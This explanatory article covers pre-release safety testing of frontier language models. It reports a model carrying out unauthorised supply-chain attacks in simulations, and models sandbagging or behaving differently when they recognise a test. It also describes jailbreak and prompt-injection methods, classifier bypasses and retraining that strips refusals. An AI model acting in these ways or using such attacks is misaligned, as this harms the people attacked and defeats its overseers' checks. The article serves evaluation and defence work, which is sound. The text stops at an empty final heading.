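# How AI Safety Research Informs the Testing of Frontier Language Models Before Release

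## What a pre-release safety evaluation is and who carries it out

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an artificial intelligence model before the public can use it. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that builds a model does most of the testing. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test some models or review the developer's evidence. Both look for a few severe dangers: help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, and harmful behaviour by the model itself when it works with little supervision. The developer then decides what protections the model needs and whether to release it.

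In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the British government's AI Security Institute described an evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is weak. This helps to check a developer's claims and shows the developer what to fix. Nobody certifies the model at the end, and the institute judged the science too young to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

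### From training to release

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, took a fairly typical path. Training a frontier model takes months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Outside testers often have to start on a checkpoint because the finished model exists only briefly before launch, and the checkpoint can differ from the finished model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes a case from November 2026 in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, had tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version.

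Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This makes ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Developers therefore also keep a helpful-only version, which is trained to answer every request. In one test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a helpful-only version had to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and slightly lower than Claude Mythos 5.1.

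Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Besides removing refusals, testers can write better prompts, train the model further on the kind of task in question, or add software that gives it tools such as internet access and file storage. Testers who put too little effort into this will underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute conceded in 2024 that its own elicitation was still far from what a well-motivated outsider might achieve, so a low score was weaker evidence that a model lacked an ability than a high score was that it had one.

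Safeguards against misuse come next. They include trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), and bans on users who abuse the model. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For cybersecurity, it chose a temporarily wider margin against attack while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers flag by mistake.

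The launch configuration is the exact combination of model, safeguards and settings that users receive. One model can have several. For example, thezvi explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the Mythos version has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers had and which safeguards were on. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions on its own), the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so customers would get a better-protected system. Measuring how much better would require a separate test.

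At release, the developer publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These reports have become long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), for example, has separate parts on internal use of the models, on safeguards, and on the models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models run in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra,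 because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Since employees may work with a model for some time before the public hears of it, a pre-release evaluation can still come after the model's first practical use.

### Ability, resistance to attack, and inclination

Testers ask three different things about a model, and computer hacking supplies a plain example of each.

To test whether a model is capable of breaking into a computer system, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a flag somewhere in a target system and the model has to find it. A computer can score the result. For other subjects, AISI has used sets of written questions, long conversations between the model and a human expert, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what matters,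 but they are slow, so in 2024 AISI was piloting a tiered system. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report, and a worrying result would trigger expert work lasting up to several weeks.

If a model can hack, a safeguard test checks whether its protections will stop a user who wants help with an attack and keeps trying after the first refusal. Testers do this by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system to find its weaknesses. They look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards are meant to block. They especially want to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of forbidden requests, so that an attacker does not need a new one for each question. Testers often express the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result. The British government's announcement *Inaugural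 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which covered two years of testing up to December 2025, reported a large improvement in safeguards, but also that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it carries out attacks nobody asked for, rather than what it can do. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software the victims rely on. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

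Propensity is the hardest of the three to measure because a model may behave differently when observed. It may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, or deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. Both are current concerns. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

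A good result on one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model that refuses every request for malware may still be able to write it, and a model that withstands every jailbreak may still do damage on its own initiative. The tests also need different setups. Capability tests work best with the safeguards off, safeguard tests are of little value unless run on the launch configuration, and propensity tests should place the model in a setting it takes for ordinary work.

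### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute has described an ideal process for setting one. The evaluator first identifies a specific way a model could contribute to serious harm, then determines which ability would remove an obstacle to that harm, and then designs tests for that ability. Before anyone runs the tests, the evaluator writes down which scores would cross the threshold.

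Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards. It judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2 and that limit its use as a replacement for scarce human experts. For a separate threshold on AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work that it can attribute to AI. It found none, and said that external testing was consistent with this.

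OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which thezvi reproduces, the model reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to outside users after judging it High in AI self-improvement. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

In practice the line is less clear. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but complained that readers could not tell what higher score would have changed it. The complaint has some merit. If nobody fixes the score in advance, a developer may compare each slightly stronger model only with the last one, and could pass the threshold through a series of small steps without any single result making that apparent.

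### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams do the largest share of pre-release safety evaluation. They have the model first, can test any checkpoint, and can change the training when they find a fault. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, while Google DeepMind pairs automated assessments with manual red-teaming by specialists. These teams are testing a product their employer wants to sell, which is the most obvious reason to have outsiders test it as well.

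Two of the outside evaluators are government bodies. One of them, UK AISI, tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the ability to act autonomously, and effects on society such as manipulation of people's beliefs. It also tests how strong their safeguards are. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on companies' goodwill.

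Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is tasked with leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign models, including for hidden malicious behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) already used the centre's new name on 12 October, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* confirmed in November that the change was recent. The centre was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is still the more useful name because its testing agreements and most of its published work date from before the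 change. According to AP, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The others are private organisations, each with its own speciality:

- METR tests how well models carry out long tasks autonomously, and it reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the latest on Opus 5.5. It takes no payment for this, though companies give it free access to their models.
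- Apollo Research tests whether a model deceives the people it works for, for example by pursuing a goal they did not set and concealing it.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests whether a model can give the practical laboratory help that someone working with dangerous viruses would need.
- Irregular, a security company, tests offensive hacking ability. In joint work with the AI Security Institute it found that recent models solve more cyber tasks when testers let them run for longer, so a tight computing budget can hide what a model is able to do.

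These testers' access varies a great deal. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff.

### From GPT-4 to the agreements of May 2026

Outside testing of this kind began on a very small scale. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could act autonomously. The team later became METR, and its report, which also covered Anthropic's Claude, is the oldest on METR's list.

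Governments followed within the year. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the institute's record, it had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to test models jointly with the new US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the US institute's first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

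The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the core work stayed largely the same. CAISI renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities.

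On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Tom's Hardware described the five as every major American frontier developer, though that leaves out Meta. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not say how many took place before release. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards for this work. The agreements are voluntary, like the British ones, and allow testing in classified settings.

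## How a research finding becomes part of an evaluation

A research finding informs an evaluation if, without it, the testers would have designed, run or interpreted the test differently. This strict definition is useful because AI developers often say that research informs their safety tests, which could mean anything from redesigning an experiment to citing a paper.

A finding informs an evaluation if the test would have been different without it. Outsiders can seldom check this directly because the alternative test never took place, but they can look for traces, such as a task the testers added or a score they recalculated. A finding that changes the test counts even if the developer then releases the model exactly as planned.

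### Three hard cases

A paper can cite a finding without using it in its evaluation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested a model whose weights it was about to release. It cites research on making such models resistant to harmful retraining, but only in the conclusion, as something that future releases may need. The study's results would be the same without that research, so it did not inform the evaluation. The paper also cites earlier demonstrations that further training can remove a model's refusals, which did inform the evaluation because they are the reason OpenAI retrained the model. Still, OpenAI already had its own experience of training models not to refuse, so perhaps no single paper was necessary. When several sources establish the same point, it is safer to credit the body of work.

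An attack that becomes public after a release can't have informed the tests before it, unless the testers knew of it privately, so the date that matters is when they learned of it. But the attack may change how people interpret the earlier result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody in a paid attack programme had found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's new defence. Within weeks, a public challenge produced one. That jailbreak is a good reason to read the programme's result more cautiously and to design the next test differently.

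Finally, someone may devise an attack during a pre-release test and later publish it as research. This happened in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), several of the 22 models attacked were still unreleased. For those models, a successful attack was a result of the evaluation. The attack informs an evaluation only when testers reuse it on another model or in a later round. Crediting research for both the original result and its reuse would count the same discovery twice.

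### From worst-case modification to an estimate of ability

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, as open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once someone has downloaded a copy, OpenAI can't take it back or add a safeguard to it.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues recognized that these refusal rates can be misleading, because a determined attacker will modify the model. In one of their tests, which asked about the five stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, the same model scored above the approximate baseline for human experts.

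So OpenAI changed what it measured. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's High level in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, High means the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI left out its third risk category, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model to be far below High there.

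Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then acted as this attacker, using the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until refusals fell to nearly zero, and checked that the model's general ability held up. Then it trained one version further in biology, with web browsing, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

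The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. OpenAI mainly compared it with o3, its own model, which it had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. It also remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training material aimed at that weakness. On outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model, with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

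Training in hacking hardly helped. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model in the comparison could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this, and the researchers estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would bring the success rate on the professional set to 75%. An attacker searching a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would attract attention.

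#### The outside review

OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method rather than repeat the work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations besides the major AI companies have the infrastructure for this kind of training. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI considered recommendations in scope only if it could carry them out within 14 business days.

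The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent.

Much of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find the error in a laboratory procedure. The o3 model had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a fault in ProtocolQA could undermine the judgement that a model was below High (METR, 2025). An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also wrote a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that could not be found online. Other changes included replacing an outdated virology test and reporting refusals separately from failures of ability.

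These changes are an unusually clear example of research informing an evaluation, because OpenAI published a list of what it had adopted. Even so, the credit isn't always certain. METR lists the extra training material on laboratory errors as a response to its advice, while Wallace and colleagues say they built it because their initial experiments had shown that the model was weakest in that area. Both may be true, in which case OpenAI might have made the change without METR.

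OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- One was to let the model make several tries at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done some of this already and expected little more from a full rerun.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, since it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.
- The last was to calculate how well an open model could fill the gaps when a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of the tests, so the exercise would reveal little.

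METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but it did not share them. Of the six recommendations METR had marked urgent, it counted five as implemented and this one as only partly addressed. This is a serious gap, because the reviewers could judge whether OpenAI had measured the model well but couldn't see how far the result was from the threshold. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to the unpublished draft from its account. It says its conclusions did not change.

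OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below High. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The outside review improved the evidence for that decision, but nothing OpenAI or METR has published suggests that it changed the outcome. OpenAI later applied the same estimate to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it made by training gpt-oss further without new biological or cybersecurity data.

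#### What the estimate leaves out

OpenAI's "worst case" estimate covers only one kind of attacker, using the methods of mid-2025. METR gives an example outside those assumptions, in which a biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and publish the result, which others could then build on. Wallace and colleagues also admit that larger datasets, better software around the model or more basic training might have made it more capable. The weights will still be available when those things get cheaper, so the estimate is likely to become too low over time.

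The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on which models are already out. Two strong competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. As with capability thresholds, small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, so Wallace and colleagues also recommend assessing absolute risk.

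OpenAI wanted an upper estimate of what the model could do, so training it on material that resembles the test made the result stronger, though such training would normally spoil it. A model that still falls short after targeted practice is better evidence of a limit than one that never had any. The delay in testing models after further training is harder to excuse, because researchers had shown by 2023 that such training could remove refusals, yet Wallace and colleagues criticise 2024 papers on open models for testing only the released version.

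### From a collection of attacks to a reusable test

A research team that breaks a model has usually found one weakness in one system. To build an evaluation from such findings, someone has to collect many attacks, check that they work, and package them so that testers can run them on the next model. The Gray Swan competition did this for attacks on AI agents.

Its subject was prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent instructions that override its proper ones. The attacker may type them directly, or the agent may come across them in outside material, such as a web page or an e-mail, which is called indirect injection. Indirect injection is a particular problem for agents because reading outside material is a large part of their work.

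The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI sponsored it with several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, for prizes totalling $171,800. They attacked anonymous agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario an assistant had to keep a patient's medical records private, and in another a shopping agent had information that its user was too young to buy a gun. New scenarios appeared each week. Software judged the attempts at first, and experts from the British and American government institutes were available to settle appeals.

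More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, but the rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. A developer that tested its agent only through the chat window would have missed the indirect attacks, which succeeded far more often.

The organisers then built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, from the successful attacks. They filtered the submissions with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. This left 4,700 attacks, which they ran against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%.

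The organisers had picked these attacks because they worked, so the high success rates on the original models partly reflect that selection. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are more informative, because neither had been in the competition and both were vulnerable to attacks written for other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models transferred especially well. The organisers also found little consistent relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be a safer agent, and have a reason to repeat the test for each release.

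A developer cannot recruit 2,000 attackers for every checkpoint, but it can run the competition's stored attacks on each one before deployment. If it reports the score in a system card, the competition has informed that evaluation even if the model does well, because the test would not otherwise exist. But the score would mean little by itself, because it depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allowed.

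#### What a stored attack loses

Competitors received feedback in real time and revised their attacks until something worked, whereas a benchmark repeats attacks that succeeded against the models of early 2025. A low score may mean that a new model is robust, or only that its defences cover those particular attacks. Failing an old test is therefore strong evidence that a model is weak, while passing it is much weaker evidence that the model is robust.

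A developer that has the attacks can train its model to resist them, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in a large dataset, and the model's score will then rise faster than its security does. To limit this, the competition's organisers planned a private leaderboard with new attacks from future competitions. They also planned to publish test cases, which other researchers need to check and improve on the work, but which developers could also train on. Scores on the private leaderboard will probably stay meaningful for longer than scores on the published cases.

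The paper also came out in July, about three months after the competition ended. That is quick by academic standards, but it was long enough for the organisers to add models that the competitors had never attacked. The agents also used simulated tools in scenarios that the organisers had written, so a company can't learn from the benchmark how much damage the same failure would do with its own permissions and customer data.

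### From a defence to a claim that attackers can test

Research also produces defences, and a developer that relies on one to release a model is claiming that the defence works. Anthropic, for example, stated its claim about Constitutional Classifiers precisely enough for people to try to refute it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company hoped the classifiers might allow it to release models that had exceeded its threshold for dangerous chemical and biological ability, provided that jailbreaks could not undo the safeguards.

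The system begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is allowed. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic uses a language model to write many examples of allowed and forbidden content, adds translations and known styles of attack, and trains classifiers on the result. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

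Sharma and colleagues tested the claim that attackers would not find a universal jailbreak, even with a lot of effort. They ran the test through HackerOne, a company whose programmes pay hackers to find faults. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

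A fault in the surrounding software let participants receive some text after the classifier had flagged it, so one report seemed to show that the classifier had failed when it had worked. This is a good reason to test the whole product in its launch configuration.

But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to launch. Anthropic then built a more practical one, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. It cut the success rate of a stored set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but the long human test had been run on the earlier version.

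#### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four participants did on the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

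The challenge showed that the defence could be broken, which Anthropic had not denied, and supported the claim that breaking it takes skilled people a lot of work. Anthropic points out that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defence. Real attackers would have other advantages, because they can take months and have no reason to report what they find.

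The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

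This works for an attacker with one imperfect jailbreak, but less well for a group. In the HackerOne programme, four reports met the half-detail standard on even the most resistant question, so participants who pooled their methods would have had some answer to all ten. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of those answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. A pass on the universal test is therefore best read as evidence about a lone novice.

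#### The redesign of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks that worked around the existing classifiers. Each classifier examined only one side of the conversation, and either side could look harmless by itself. The team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which examines the answer together with the question.

That made the system use more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a tiny classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Human attackers tested each version. A "high-risk" find in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

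| System | Attack queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older two-classifier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

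The cost saving is very large and hard to dispute, but the improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would expect to find one or two high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding one is very weak evidence that the final version is stronger. Even at the older system's rate, they would expect fewer than four, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The three newer systems together give firmer evidence, with 8 high-risk attacks in roughly 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. But the team changed the questions and the payments between rounds, so this comparison is also rough.

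Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, about half the effort that went into the public challenge a year earlier, and none found a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in the paid programme for the two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of such a test depends heavily on who takes part, and a bounty attracts only some of the people a developer should worry about.

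To keep training data out of the test, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from attackers whose work had never been used in training. They were less strict when they combined two classifiers, choosing the weighting that did best on the test set itself. This probably had little effect, since an equal weighting did almost as well, and the final version was also tested against live attackers.

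Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse advice than the model could give. It would be a mistake to rely on this, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that somebody will find one that reduces accuracy less.

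Anthropic published the redesign almost a year after the public challenge. The weaknesses it was meant to fix include vulnerability to a type of attack that had succeeded in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues say they found this vulnerability through their own additional testing, so it is unclear whether the challenge changed the design or only exposed the same problem. Anthropic may well have improved its products before it published the paper, but other developers and outside evaluators would have had to wait for the details.

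## How resistance to attack is measured

Just in testing its classifiers, Anthropic measured resistance to attack in four ways: the attack success rate, the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, the estimated hours attackers spent, and whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another because each one captures a different aspect of resistance.

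| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often do the attacks in this collection work? | Whether a better attack exists |
| Success within *k* attempts | How likely is an attacker to succeed at least once in *k* tries? | Whether one success is enough to do harm |
| Existence of a universal jailbreak | Can one method unlock a whole class of forbidden requests? | How hard the method is to find |
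| Expert hours to find one | How much skilled work did these testers need? | How long anyone else would need |
| Ability that survives the jailbreak | How good are the answers once the safeguards have failed? | How easily an attacker gets that far |

The success rate of attacks can be misleading by itself. In the Gray Swan competition, only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model was successfully attacked at least once.

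### What a success rate depends on

An attack success rate depends as much on the attacks as on the model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, demonstrated this in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 combinations put together by experts. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

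Among the random combinations, 6.3% qualified against xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Both rounds used the same models and building blocks, so the difference came from the people choosing the combinations.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack's success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. A red team that compares one method's success on a single try with another method's best result from several tries makes the same mistake as someone who compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know which forbidden requests the testers used, what they counted as success, and what resources and information the attacker had.

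Scoring can also introduce errors. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a simple program that looks for certain phrases, and any of them can be wrong. Even a rule that is applied without error may not measure harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and then measure it perfectly.

Even when measured accurately, an average compliance rate doesn't show how well a model resists repeated attempts. Two models could each comply with 10% of forbidden requests on the first try. If one always answers the same tenth of the requests and refuses the rest, an attacker gains nothing by asking again. If the other has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries per request would get answers to about 99.5% of them.

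### A worked example

If testers make 300 independent attempts to attack a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate this would be even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 3/300, or 1%.

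If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To show that this attacker has no more than a 5% chance, testers would have to lower their upper bound on the success rate to about 0.026% per attempt, which would take roughly 11,700 attempts without a success. Software can make that many attempts, but a human red team would struggle to.

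All of this assumes that the attacker's methods resemble the testers'. FAR.AI's results suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong, since an expert using the same components did more than ten times better than chance.

### Why a universal jailbreak changes the calculation

The calculation also treats each attempt as independent of the others. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption, because once an attacker has found one, nearly every later request succeeds.

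Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten forbidden questions. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker will need about 100 attempts per answer, or 1,000 in all, and the developer will have many chances to notice. Now suppose instead that 1% of the methods an attacker might try are universal jailbreaks, which work on every question, and the rest never work. The attacker will need about 100 attempts to find a working method and only a handful more to get all the answers. If the attacker then publishes the method, others can skip the search. Testers who tried each method once would measure a 1% success rate in both cases.

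The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Three hundred prompts based on the same three ideas provide little more evidence than three prompts, since a defence that stops one version of an idea will probably stop the others. Timm and colleagues correct for redundant attacks when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI requires it to work on more than 75% of requests in one area. The think tank CNAS (2026) requires the same additional text to work on many different requests, possibly in unrelated areas. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the method be trivial to apply to a new question and that the answer be the same as unrestricted access would provide. An attack that worked on 80% of cyber requests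 and on nothing else would be universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Clymer and colleagues'. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without their definition.

A claim that a model resists attack should also state how much effort went into attacking it. If a team finds jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 300 hours would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about one per 100 hours. But this bound applies only to that team, with its skills, tools and motivation. The rate isn't steady in practice either, because people learn from failed attacks and may get much better at finding jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

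### Fixed and adaptive tests

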